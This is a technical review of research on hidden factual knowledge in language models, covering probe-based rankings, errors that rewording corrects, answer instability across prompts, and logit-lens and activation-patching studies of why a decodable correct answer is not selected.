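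The 1% limit is looser than the sampling condition, because an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples probably has a true probability below 0.3%.

The Volvo question does not meet the strict test, although it appears to. In the samples, the model never produced "Volvo Buses", the answer in the dataset, but it did produce "Volvo", which also counts as correct.

Luck can explain very few of these cases. The grading figures for the spouse questions cover about 315,000 answers from the three models, which implies more than 200 different candidates per question. Random scores would rank the true answer above 200 wrong ones about once in 200 tries, but the probe ranked it first in roughly one in six of the questions where sampling had failed completely (9% out of 56%). Chance matters more on questions with few candidates, such as the Volvo one, but it would have to matter far more on most questions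 to explain a rate of one in six.

It is harder to rule out that the probe responds to the form of the added answer. That answer comes from a database, while its competitors come from the model's own samples, some of which contain extra text or odd wording. The correct answers used to train the probe also matched the database exactly, so the probe could have learned to favour a clean, standard name. Classifiers trained on words alone did no better than guessing, which is evidence against this, but that test covered correct and wrong answers in general, not specifically the ones the researchers added.

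Grading errors also matter because one wrong label can change K\*. Human checks of 1,080 answers put the grader's accuracy at 99.96% on the spouse questions. With 200 answers per question, about 8% of questions would still have at least one wrong label. The errors found were all wrong answers marked as correct. These would usually lower K\*, because the probe would have to rank the mislabelled answer above every other wrong answer. They are therefore unlikely to have created the effect.

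In the same test, adding the true answer did not raise the average K\* of plain probability in any of the 12 combinations. This is expected, because an answer too improbable to appear in 1,000 samples will rarely be more probable than all the wrong answers that did appear.

### From a better ranking to a better answer

Gekhman and colleagues also measured how often the top-ranked answer was correct, and the table gives the percentages. "Perfect choice" means picking a correct answer whenever the samples contain one.

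| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Perfect choice | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |
| Probe, with the true answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |

The researchers report that the probe improves on greedy decoding by 12%, or 2.5 percentage points. It beats taking the most probable answer by 1.4 points. That is a small gain for generating 1,000 answers to every question, and the probe still gets almost half of the questions wrong where at least one sample is correct.

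Adding the true answer to the sampled candidates raises accuracy to 32.0%. This is only a diagnostic, since it requires already knowing the true answer, but the increase indicates how much accuracy is lost because some correct answers never appear among the samples. On the remaining 68% of questions, the probe selects a wrong answer even when the correct one is among the candidates.

Which model has the most hidden knowledge depends on whether one looks at the whole ranking or only at the top of it. Gemma has by far the largest relative gap in K, but the probe improves its accuracy by only 1 point, compared with 3.3 points for Llama, which has the smallest gap. Adding the true answer to the candidates also helps Gemma least, by 3.9 points compared with 11.9 for Mistral.

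Gekhman and colleagues explain why the two can diverge. Suppose a question has two correct answers, c₁ and c₂, and three wrong ones. One model ranks them c₁, w₁, w₂, w₃, c₂, and another ranks them w₁, c₁, c₂, w₂, w₃. The first model's top answer is correct even though it gets only three of the six pairs right, for a K of 0.50. The second model gets four pairs right, for a K of 0.67, but its top answer is wrong. (The paper's appendix gives 3/10 and 4/10, which divides by all ten pairs of answers instead of the six that the definition counts.)

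A high K is also less impressive than it sounds when there are many competitors. If one correct answer faces n − 1 wrong ones, and each comparison succeeds independently with probability K, then

chance that the correct answer comes first = Kⁿ⁻¹

With a K of 0.9 and 29 wrong answers, the chance that the right answer outranks all of them would be 0.9²⁹, or about 5%, if the comparisons were independent. The true chance will usually be higher, because an answer with a high score tends to beat all its competitors. But the calculation shows how a probe can rank most pairs correctly and still rarely put the right answer first.

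The same reasoning applies to the 30-sample test. The 29 Caerleon responses all give the same answer, and the probe's scores for them are probably similar. If Blaenavon scores higher than one of them, it will probably score higher than most of the others.

### P(True) and other rival scores

P(True) was the best external score in all 12 combinations. It uses only the model's output, so whatever it ranks well doesn't count as hidden under the definition, even if the model would never generate the answer. In Llama, the probe's lead over the two probability scores was much larger than its lead over P(True). Asking Llama whether a proposed answer is correct reveals much of what it fails to produce on its own.

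This leaves two possibilities for the Welsh puzzle. A model that answers "Caerleon" might still give Blaenavon a higher P(True), in which case it can recognise the right answer but rarely generates it. Or it might also rate Caerleon higher, in which case only the hidden states favour the correct answer. Orgad and colleagues did not report P(True) as a method for choosing among the 30 responses, so their results don't show which is the case. The accuracy table of Gekhman and colleagues also omits P(True), although P(True) was the strongest competing method by K.

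P(True) may also perform better with solved examples in its prompt. The 1,000-sample study included none, although Kadavath and colleagues had found in 2022 that 20 examples made this score much more reliable. The probe learned from 2,000 labelled pairs. A fairer comparison would use the same labelled data to combine P(True) with the two probability scores. The combined score would still be external, because it would use only output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues also tried asking the models to state a numerical confidence, but this worked poorly.

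*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models generate their own answers, a baseline using just ten features of the visible text matches or beats hidden-state probes. It also warns that rule-based grading can create a false signal that probes learn. This is a concern for the 30-sample test, which mostly graded answers by searching their text for the reference answer. It is less of a concern for the 1,000-sample study because that study used a language model as the grader.

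The same paper includes a task designed so that a candidate answer's text gives no clue to whether it is correct. An ant moves around a grid, and each candidate answer gives a final position. The wrong candidates are the correct positions from other questions, so a classifier that saw only the candidate scored exactly 0.50. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and a measure based on the model's outputs scored 0.59. On paths too long for the model to follow, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.54. The short-path results support the idea that hidden states can contain information about correctness that the outputs don't show, at least for a task the model can partly work out.

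### Larger models and other models' hidden states

Gekhman and colleagues later repeated their main experiment on Qwen3-32B, with 200 samples per question instead of 1,000. The probe again had a higher K and K\* than every external score on all four relations, and the average gap in K was 12.5%.

The effect therefore also appears in a model about four times as large as the original three. It is unclear whether the effect shrinks with size, because Qwen's gap is close to the 14% gap of the much smaller Llama, and the four models come from four different developers. With fewer samples, the probe also has fewer rare wrong answers to rank against the right one. Outside researchers cannot run the test on the leading commercial models, whose hidden states are not public.

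Gekhman and colleagues also define knowledge more narrowly than people usually do. They acknowledge that their measure doesn't check related facts, such as whether a model that ranks Paris first as the capital of France also places Paris in France. Each of their questions has a short answer with a single correct entity, so the 40% gap may not apply to explanations or to questions with several right answers.

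A high K also doesn't show that the information is unique to the model that produced the answers. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared probes on a model's own hidden states with probes on another model's, and found no real difference across whole datasets. On questions where the models disagreed, probes on a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual tasks and none on mathematical reasoning.

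## Right under one prompt, wrong under another

The evidence for hidden knowledge so far depends on trained probes, which may pick up patterns that the model never uses. A simpler test uses only the model's answers. If a model answers a question correctly under one wording and wrongly under another, it was able to produce the correct answer, so the error isn't simply due to a lack of knowledge.

### Errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge

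Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, used this idea to sort the errors of Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They put three example questions with answers, such as one asking for the capital of France, before each test question, then collected one greedy answer and five samples at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the model as knowing the answer if all six responses contained the reference answer, and attributed the error to missing knowledge (labelled HK−) if none did.

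A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), reports that each model knew about two-thirds of the answers in TriviaQA and about a third of those in Natural Questions. Only 3% to 5% of questions fell between known and unknown, and both papers exclude them.

Calling six failures under one prompt "missing knowledge" overstates what they show. The Welsh question would almost certainly get this label, even though Orgad and colleagues' probe picked out the correct answer.

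Simhi and colleagues then changed the prompt for the questions each model knew and classified any wrong greedy answer as an error despite knowledge (HK+). The table gives the range of error rates across the three models. The last row comes from *HACK*.

| What the new prompt contains | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to be accurate | 4–5% | 8–12% |
| A request in the voice of some character, such as a shy student | 4–6% | 9–13% |
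| A story, with typos, in which a weak student called Bob only needs to pass a test | 4–6% | 9–14% |
| Three questions with wrong answers | 11–18% | 16–24% |
| Neutral instructions like those of ordinary users | 4–5% | 7–11% |

For example, Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the plain prompt, but named the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

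The story about Bob and the wrong examples are weaker evidence, since a model trained to continue text can be expected to follow a run of wrong answers with another. The accuracy instruction and the neutral prompts avoid this problem. However, the accuracy instruction came with one solved example instead of three, and that difference may have changed the answers instead. When Simhi and colleagues varied the examples, temperature and answer length in the knowledge test, the resulting labels agreed on only 92% to 94% of questions on average. The mild prompts may therefore affect answers no more than almost any other change of prompt would.

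To see whether the two types of error look different inside the model, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the hidden state of the answer's last token. It had to distinguish correct answers, errors despite knowledge and errors from missing knowledge, with equal numbers of each. All the answers came from similar prompts, so the classifier couldn't rely on recognising the prompt. Guessing would give 33% accuracy, and the classifier reached 60% to 70% when the prompts contained wrong examples and about 50% with the milder prompts.

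These figures don't by themselves show that the two types of error differ. A classifier that recognised every correct answer but guessed between the two types of error would score

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 67%

Simhi and colleagues report similar trends in a separate test with only the two types of error, which is more direct evidence. Even there, the classifier may only be detecting whether the question is familiar to the model, which is close to what the labels measure.

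### Confident errors despite knowledge

When a model gives a wrong answer despite knowing the right one, the new prompt may just have made it unsure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, February 2025) tested this on the same three models, their instruction-trained versions and the larger Gemma-2-27B, using the Bob story and a new prompt in which a child asks for help with a school project.

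They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy over samples at T = 1. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that gave the fewest confident errors and unconfident correct answers combined. Between 10% and 40% of the errors despite knowledge still counted as confident. *HACK* reports a similar 9% to 43%.

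These are shares of a small number of errors. With the child's prompt on TriviaQA, Mistral gave wrong answers to about 3.5% of the questions it knew. About a fifth of those errors were confident, or roughly 0.7% of the questions it knew.

"Confident" can also mean quite different degrees of certainty. In that test, the cut-off for Mistral was a probability of 0.5, but about a fifth of its instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

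Some of the errors may be correct answers. The researchers removed 10% to 45% of the initial cases because of problems such as synonyms and missing answers, but two of their six published examples still look doubtful. One model was asked for the measure of the number of species in an area and answered "species richness", the standard term, but the reference answer is "biodiversity". Another named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*. She played the part in the 2018 remake, while the reference answer, June Lockhart, played it in the original.

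A better example is how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered when asked which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off. It correctly answered hydrogen chloride under the plain prompt, but under the child's prompt it answered hydrogen gas with a probability of 0.98 and a semantic entropy of almost zero.

To check whether such cases are just noise, the researchers compared the confident errors under the two prompts. They divided the number of questions in both sets by the number in either, then did the same for 10,000 random selections of the same number of errors. When they measured confidence by token probability, the overlap was 18% to 36%, compared with 3% to 13% for the random selections. The overlap was also greater than chance in every case with the other two measures (p < 0.001).

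The effect is therefore real, but part of it isn't specific to confident errors. The least confident errors overlapped by 10% to 29%, also more than chance. Confident errors overlapped more in all 12 comparisons, though by only 3 to 10 points in the models without instruction training. Much of the overlap may occur because a model's level of confidence on a question carries over from one prompt to another.

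### Stable accuracy, unstable answers

Two prompts can't show how widely an answer varies. *Rethinking Hallucinations*, from February 2026, tested 16 open-weight models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks with 10 to 50 versions of each prompt. It counted the option with the highest length-adjusted probability as the model's answer. This involves no random sampling, so any change in the answer must come from the prompt.

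Llama2-13B-Chat scored 35% on the medical benchmark Med-HALT, and its accuracy hardly varied across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. But its answer changed at least once on 61% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy and changed its answer on only 31%.

Counting a question as unstable after a single changed answer is strict, so the researchers also calculated the chance that two randomly chosen prompts produce the same answer, and called a question stable if this was at least 0.8. With 20 prompts, an 18–2 split gives 0.81 and counts as stable, while 17–3 gives 0.73 and does not. An error can therefore be called "persistent" even if a few prompts produce a different answer.

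Llama3-8B-Instruct persistently chose Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up a bus seat to a white passenger, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. When asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life, it switched between the two.

Answers were more stable on TruthfulQA than on Med-HALT, perhaps partly because the researchers varied the prompts differently. They reordered the solved examples for TruthfulQA and the answer options for Med-HALT, and some models favour options in particular positions.

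The study also tested four simple detectors, such as asking the model whether its chosen answer is correct. On three benchmarks, the detectors' average scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of 12 tests, but between correct and incorrect answers in only 6. Such a detector could easily miss the Rosa Parks error.

Later work found similar instability outside multiple choice. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased factual and mathematical questions. Accuracy usually changed little between paraphrases, but in some cases 23% or more of the answers switched between right and wrong.

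### Errors that rewording corrects

Faghih and colleagues also found that models often answer at least one paraphrase correctly, and suggest that the knowledge is present but "inconsistently retrieved". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026) tests this formally on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each question has 450 versions, which combine 30 paraphrases, three instructions and five decoding settings. If the model gets the original question wrong but any version right, the error counts as correctable by rewording.

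With ten paraphrases, 62% of the wrongly answered questions were correctable and 36% were not. In the other 2%, the model never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once. Adding an instruction that allowed "I don't know" left the correctable share almost unchanged at 64%, but cut the uncorrectable share to 4% and raised the uncertain share to 32%. So for most of the questions that no paraphrase corrected, the model would express uncertainty at least once if given the option.

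The uncorrectable share is an upper limit, because another paraphrase can turn an uncorrectable error into a correctable one but never the reverse. As the researchers added paraphrases, 18% to 24% of the uncorrectable errors became correctable. The labels were fairly stable after about ten paraphrases.

The label "correctable" is also generous. For the median correctable question, only about five of the 30 paraphrases (17%) worked on Gemma and about four (13%) on Llama. Such a question would be very unlikely to pass the six-out-of-six test used by Simhi and colleagues, who might well classify the error as missing knowledge.

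### Why repeated sampling can miss the effect of a prompt

Sampling the same prompt repeatedly draws from one fixed set of probabilities, whereas a new prompt changes the hidden states and therefore the probabilities themselves. Suppose a question has one wrong and one correct answer, each a single token long, and let g be the wrong answer's logit minus the correct one's. Then

probability of the wrong answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

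If g is 4 under one prompt, the wrong answer has a probability of 99.97% at T = 0.5, and there is a 99.5% chance that all 15 samples will be wrong. Such a result would meet the strict definition of a self-consistent error. If another prompt changes g to −4, there is a 99.5% chance that all 15 samples will be correct. Taking more samples from the first prompt would provide almost no evidence that the model answers correctly under the second.

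The reverse can happen too. If g is 0.5 under every prompt, greedy decoding always gives the wrong answer, but 38% of samples at T = 1 are correct. Stability across samples and stability across prompts are therefore separate properties, which gives four combinations:

| | Most likely answer stays the same across prompts | Most likely answer changes with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Samples agree** | Rosa Parks as the first to refuse to give up her seat | Hydrogen gas from hydrochloric acid under the child's prompt, hydrogen chloride under the plain one |
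| **Samples vary** | Coventry Street as the Monopoly property south of the Thames (17 of 30 samples) | The tortoise or the hare as the faster animal |

Only the hydrochloric acid example has been tested with both repeated sampling and different prompts. The Monopoly question was tested only with repeated sampling, and the Rosa Parks and tortoise questions only with different prompts, so the places of these three in the table are partly assumed.

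The top right cell matters most for detection. Semantic entropy would miss the hydrogen gas error, but a second prompt exposes it. Neither method would expose an error in the top left cell. To study where in the network the two prompts lead to different answers, researchers copy activations from one run to another.

### Supplied answers and lucky guesses

A correct answer under a new wording may not come from stored knowledge, because the wording itself may help. If a paraphrase of the *Lost in Space* question mentioned the 1960s, it would rule out Molly Parker. The researchers behind *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* checked their paraphrases for such hints. They also calculated

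log P(correct answer | paraphrase) − log P(correct answer | original question)

The differences centred on zero for both correctable and uncorrectable errors, so the paraphrases didn't generally hint at the answer. But a few paraphrases can still help when the average is near zero, and one is enough to make an error count as correctable. The calculation also can't distinguish a hint from better recall, since either would make the correct answer more probable.

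This objection is weaker against Simhi and colleagues because their solved examples are about unrelated facts. The examples show what sort of answer to give but rarely contain the answer itself.

Lucky guesses are a bigger problem for any test that needs only one success. If a model guesses independently among ten plausible answers, the chance that at least one of 30 paraphrases gets the right one is

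1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

The success rates of 13% and 17% for the median correctable question are about what a model would get by guessing among six to eight plausible answers. Guessing is less likely to explain successes on questions with hundreds of possible answers, such as those asking for an obscure person's name. The share of paraphrases that produce the right answer is therefore more informative than whether any of them does.

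A model guessing independently among ten options would get six out of six right only once in a million tries. But six answers to the same prompt at a low temperature aren't independent, because a model that gives one guess a high probability will usually repeat it. The polar bear is an obvious guess for Greenland, so Llama-3.1-8B could have passed the knowledge test without having learned the fact. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to determine whether a model truly knows a fact, and accordingly treats disagreement between paraphrases as a practical sign of unstable answers. Asking which animal is on Greenland's coat of arms would test a related fact, but the same guess would be right there too.

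## From a decodable answer to the answer the model gives

Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear under one prompt and the Arctic fox under another, so the ranking of the competing tokens at the readout must have changed. Such an error can occur whenever another token gets a higher logit than the right one, even if the hidden states encode the right answer.

As an invented example, suppose a hidden state contains just two numbers, a 2 for evidence in favour of Blaenavon and a 3 for a general tendency to answer Caerleon. A probe that reads only the first number finds the right answer, Blaenavon. The model's readout subtracts the second number from the first and gets −1. Because the result is negative, the model writes Caerleon.

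Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, measured decoding and selection separately at the first token of the answer. They asked eight Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters 500 questions from PopQA, and later asked five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters the same questions. The questions are hard for models of this size, and the original eight failed to select the correct first token on 72% to 85% of them.

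### Readable answers and the selection margin

To test whether the correct answer could be decoded, Ruscio and Thompson looked at the layers between 40% and 90% of the way through the network. They compared the correct answer's first token with decoys taken from answers to other questions of the same kind, such as other directors for a question about a film's director. The correct token counts as readable if its best score in these layers is higher than the best score of every decoy. Without the decoys, a hidden state that merely gave directors' names high scores would pass the test.

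To test selection, they checked whether the correct token had the highest logit at the readout, ignoring tokens without a letter or digit. The selection margin is the correct token's lead over its strongest rival:

margin = logit of the correct token − logit of the strongest rival

A negative margin means the model selects the wrong token. The next table uses invented numbers and treats each town as a single token.

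| | Blaenavon (correct) | Caerleon (rival) | Best decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in a middle layer | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Logit at the readout | 11 | 14 | 9 |

Blaenavon scores higher than the best decoy in the middle layer, so it can be decoded there. At the readout, its margin over Caerleon is 11 − 14 = −3, which makes Caerleon about 20 times as likely (e³ ≈ 20). The real counts of 29 to 1 would correspond to a margin of about −3.4 if the model chose the town with a single token.

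Caerleon is also ahead in the middle layer. The rival can be any word or number, not just one of the decoys, so a readable answer may never have been in the lead. "Readable but not selected" therefore doesn't imply that later layers replaced a correct answer that had been in the lead.

### How many errors have a readable answer

Ruscio and Thompson measured readability with the ordinary logit lens, a tuned lens that first converts a middle-layer state into an estimate of the final one, and a trained probe that scores each candidate token against the hidden state. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe with a randomly chosen candidate labelled as correct. The table gives the share of failures with a readable answer. A dash marks an unreported result.

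| Method | Eight original models | Five Qwen3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8% | 26.8–33.4% |
| Tuned lens | 33.3–42.5% | 33.6–40.7% |
| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8% | 25.1–27.7% |
| Probe with random labels | 10.0–14.9% | 11.5–13.5% |
| All three methods agree | 9.8–16.0% | – |

The trained probe beats its control by 14 to 21 percentage points in all eight models, so the candidates and the training procedure don't fully explain its success. But the control's success rate is still a third to a half of the probe's, so a figure of 30% readable errors overstates how often the probe has found real evidence for the answer.

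The three methods also pick out different errors, and in Llama-3.1-8B they agree on 13.4% of failures. If they were independent, they would agree on about 4.6% (0.360 × 0.425 × 0.302), so they respond to something in common. That might be evidence about the particular fact or a preference for answers that are common in general. The random-label control doesn't rule out the second explanation for the trained probe, because a probe trained on random labels cannot learn which answers tend to be correct.

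### Raising the support for the correct token

Readability shows nothing about how close the correct token came to being selected. To study that, Ruscio and Thompson edited the final hidden state just before the readout. Each token has its own vector in the readout matrix, and its logit depends on how far the hidden state h extends in that vector's direction. They call this distance the token's support. With u as the correct token's direction, scaled to length 1, the edit is

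h′ = h + (T − u·h) u

T is the median support that correct answers had when the model succeeded. The edit moves the correct token's support to exactly this level.

In the invented example, suppose that T is 16 and that every token's vector has length 1, which makes support and logit equal. The edit raises Blaenavon from 11 to 16. It also raises Caerleon, because the two towns' vectors point in partly similar directions. If their cosine similarity is 0.25, Caerleon gains 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 and rises from 14 to 15.25, so Blaenavon is now ahead by 0.75. If Caerleon had started at 15, it would have reached 16.25 and stayed ahead.

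| Change to the final hidden state | Result | Eight original models | Five Qwen3 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the correct token's support to the level of successes | Correct first token | 83.0–92.2% | 47.0–85.4% |
| Set only the rival's support to the level of successes | Correct first token | 2.6–7.6% | 1.2–5.9% |
| Both | Correct first token | 85.6–96.7% | 67.3–91.5% |
| Random change of the same size | Correct first token | 0–0.6% | 0–0.8% |
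| Set the correct token's support to the level of successes | Correct full answer | 30.5–38.0% | 20.7–37.1% |

For Qwen3, the rival's support could only go down. Ruscio and Thompson could predict almost perfectly which edits would fail by calculating whether the rival would stay ahead, as in the example. That accuracy follows from the arithmetic of the readout, so it isn't a separate finding about the model. In the Qwen3 series, the rival would have stayed ahead in 51% of failures in the smallest model and 14% in the largest.

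The high recovery rates show that the model would select the correct token if that token had enough support. They don't show that the model had stored the answer, because the researchers had to know the answer to choose the direction of the edit. Giving a wrong town the same support would presumably make the model select that town in many cases too. The random change is a weak control for this possibility, since a random direction among thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to every token's vector.

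The rates also depend on the target. In Llama-3.2-1B, recovery falls from 83% to 32% when the target is the lower quartile of successes instead of the median.

Changing only the rival gave poor results, which suggests that failures differ from successes mainly because the correct answer has weak support, and less because the rival is unusually strong. We would also expect weak support if the model had never properly learned the fact.

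The March 2026 version of the paper reported that raising the correct token's support almost never worked in Qwen2.5-3B. Its code normalised the final hidden state twice, so the reconstructed logits matched the model's own top token only 16% of the time. In the October 2026 revision, raising the correct token's support works on 91% of that model's failures. Ruscio and Thompson also changed the prompts and the set of failures, so they don't attribute the whole reversal to the coding error. They also withdrew their division of models into those limited by weak support for the correct token and those limited by strong competing tokens.

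### From one token to a full answer

Correcting the first token still leaves most of the answers wrong. The edit changes only that token, and the model generates the rest of the answer as usual. For instance, "hydrogen gas" and "hydrogen chloride" begin with the same word, so selecting "hydrogen" wouldn't correct the error about hydrochloric acid.

Even so, the edit does more than stop the model from starting with punctuation. In the Qwen3 models, restricting the first token to words and numbers alone produced a correct full answer on only 1.5% to 5.0% of failures. Given the first token of the true answer as a hint, the model can complete the name in roughly a fifth to two-fifths of cases. Some of these completions may reflect stored knowledge of the fact, but others may be easy because few well-known names begin with that token.

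### Readable errors are no easier to correct

Ruscio and Thompson paired each readable failure with an unreadable one that had a similar margin. Under the logit lens, the edit worked less often on the readable failures in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, and the difference was statistically clear in five. In Llama-3.1-8B, it worked on 75% of the readable failures and 92% of the unreadable ones. If a readable answer were almost ready to be written, the edit should have worked better on the readable failures.

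Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. The edit moves every correct token to the same level of support, so a token that starts closer to that level gets a smaller push. Suppose two failures both have a margin of −3 and the target is 16. A correct token with a support of 11 gains 5, which is enough to overtake most rivals. One with a support of 14 gains only 2 and stays behind. The readable failures received smaller edits in all eight models, so their lower recovery rate doesn't mean that readable answers are generally harder to bring out.

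For the original eight models, the researchers matched records by question text, so a repeated question could receive another record's label, and they describe these comparisons as provisional. The Qwen3 runs used unique identifiers and showed differences in the same direction, ranging from 8 to 31 points, with three of the five statistically clear.

### Common words explain few of the errors

A familiar explanation for factual errors is that a model prefers common names to rare ones. Ruscio and Thompson tested this by splitting the margin into two parts. With w_c and w_r as the readout vectors of the correct token and the rival, and h̄ as the average final hidden state over all the questions,

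margin = (w_c − w_r)·h̄ + (w_c − w_r)·(h − h̄)

The first term is the correct token's advantage or disadvantage before accounting for the specific question, and the second is what the question adds. Blaenavon's margin of −3 might be −2 from the average state and −1 from the question.

The average state favoured the rival in 67% to 82% of failures, and the logits it produced correlated with how common each token is in ordinary text (r = 0.50 to 0.57). The correlation suggests a bias towards common words, but the 67% to 82% figure is weak evidence that this bias causes the failures. The rival is, by definition, the highest-scoring alternative out of thousands of tokens, so it will usually be one that the average state favours.

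After the direction associated with frequency was removed from the final hidden state, the correct token ranked first in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% after a random change. In the Qwen3 models, removing the direction worked no better than the random change. The direction may carry other information too, so these results don't measure the effect of frequency alone, but they make it unlikely that a preference for common words is all that explains most of these errors.

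### Copying activations from a successful prompt

Editing the final state requires knowing the true answer. Ruscio and Thompson also ran a test in which the extra support came from the model's own processing of the same question. They wrote each question in four formats, such as "Question: ... Answer:" and "Q: ... A:", and looked for questions that the model answered correctly in one format but not in another. They then ran the model on the successful prompt, saved some of its internal vectors, and inserted them at the last token of the failing prompt while the rest of the network ran normally.

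As a control, they inserted vectors from a successful prompt about a different fact. If these vectors also helped, the benefit might come from the prompt's format or from a general readiness to answer.

| What they copied | Correct first token, same fact | Correct first token, different fact |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state entering the last quarter of layers | 55.6–88.9% | 0–12.0% |
| Only the MLP outputs in the last quarter | 50.0–90.0% | 0–9.7% |
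| Only the attention outputs in the last quarter | 24.4–64.0% | 0–35.5% |
| Both kinds of output in an equal number of middle layers | 38.9–74.2% | – |
| Both kinds of output in an equal number of early layers | 20.6–45.0% | – |

Attention is the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP processes each token's vector separately. In all eight models, copying MLP outputs from the same fact helped significantly more than copying them from a different fact. For attention outputs, the difference was significant in only two models. In Llama-3.2-3B, attention outputs from the same fact and from a different one worked equally often (35.5%), so any help they gave there wasn't specific to the fact.

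The success of copying the whole hidden state isn't very surprising, because the state already contains three-quarters of the successful computation. The low rates with a different fact are more informative, because they show that the transferred support is specific to the answer. The results for early and middle layers also indicate that the model's processing of the two prompts diverges well before the readout. An error can therefore begin with weak retrieval of the fact, long before the model selects a token.

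Copying the hidden state at the layer where the logit lens read the correct token most strongly had no statistically significant advantage over copying it at another layer in the same range. So the lens can show that the answer is readable without identifying the step that determines whether the model gives it.

Such pairs of prompts are also uncommon, with only 18 to 45 found for each of the eight models. The results therefore describe a minority of questions, which the model could answer correctly, and may not apply to facts that it gets wrong in every format. The Qwen3 search went through more questions to find 60 pairs per model, and copying the hidden state worked on 67% to 90% of them.

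### When the wrong answer takes over

Researchers often use the logit lens to track how candidate tokens rank from layer to layer. An early ranking is not strictly a provisional answer, however. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that the highest-scoring token at layer 10 may lose its place later, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a high-ranking token.

Some evidence suggests that the answer is determined in the late layers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, examined answers to which Mistral-7B gave a probability of at least 0.95. When the answer was wrong, the gap between the model's two highest-scoring tokens stayed close to zero through about 85% of the layers, then grew to more than 4 logits within three layers. Correct answers followed almost the same path, so the late increase can't by itself explain why some answers are wrong.

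How highly a model ranks the correct token depends on the fact. Huang and colleagues found that in confident errors on TriviaQA, the correct answer's first token had a median rank of 6 in Mistral-7B and 5 in Qwen3-8B. On the more obscure questions in PopQA, the median ranks were 42 and 16. A rank of 5 out of tens of thousands of tokens is more compatible with a model that encoded the answer but scored another token higher, and a rank of 42 with one that barely learned the fact. Neither rank is proof, since a model can also rank a plausible guess highly.

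In other cases, the model shifts to the wrong answer gradually over many layers, and the last layer only completes the change. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) examines a prompt in which "river" shows that "bank" means a riverbank, but the model answers in the financial sense. It finds that words such as "water" are still prominent at layer 15, but that "money" and "finance" have largely displaced them by layers 23 and 27.

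### Counting letters

Factual questions always leave some doubt about whether the model learned the answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) reduced this doubt by asking models to count how often a letter appears in a word, such as "i" in "distribution", a task where the prompt contains everything needed. They tested Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered 1.

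Linear probes did far better, recovering the count from the hidden state at the end of the word with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, on words held out from training. Datta and colleagues report that the count was decodable whether or not the model's answer was correct.

The probe results don't quite support their conclusion that the models compute the right answer and then suppress it. If a hidden state stores a word's spelling, a linear probe may be able to work out the count from it even if the model never does. Some of the information also fails to reach the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the number. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's accuracy dropped below 80% there.

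To look for suppression, the researchers took about 100 wrong answers and used the logit lens to track

gap = P(answer the model gave) − P(correct answer)

In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention widened this gap by about 9 percentage points and its MLP by about 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP accounted for nearly all of the effect, widening the gap by about 7.5 points. However, the gap grows whether a component pushes the correct number down or pushes "1" up. A strong tendency to answer "1" could therefore produce this pattern without any component specifically suppressing the correct count.

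For more direct evidence, Datta and colleagues also changed the word or the letter in a prompt, inserted activations from the original prompt, and measured how much of the original answer's lead returned. Inserting the activations of one attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B instead shrank the lead by 10% to 15%, so that head does seem to work against the correct count. But the test used only prompts on which the model had originally favoured the correct number, so it doesn't show that the same head causes the errors.

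The pattern was much the same in the larger models and the instruction-tuned ones. Datta and colleagues didn't test models with more than 9 billion parameters or let the models write out the letters before answering.

### Does the model use what a probe can read?

Removing information tests more directly whether the network was using it than copying or editing does, since those can add support for an answer. In 60 readable failures per model, Ruscio and Thompson removed the correct token's direction at the layer where the logit lens read it most strongly. The final margin fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while removing the same amount along a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. The readable evidence was therefore still contributing to the correct token's logit, even though the model gave a different token.

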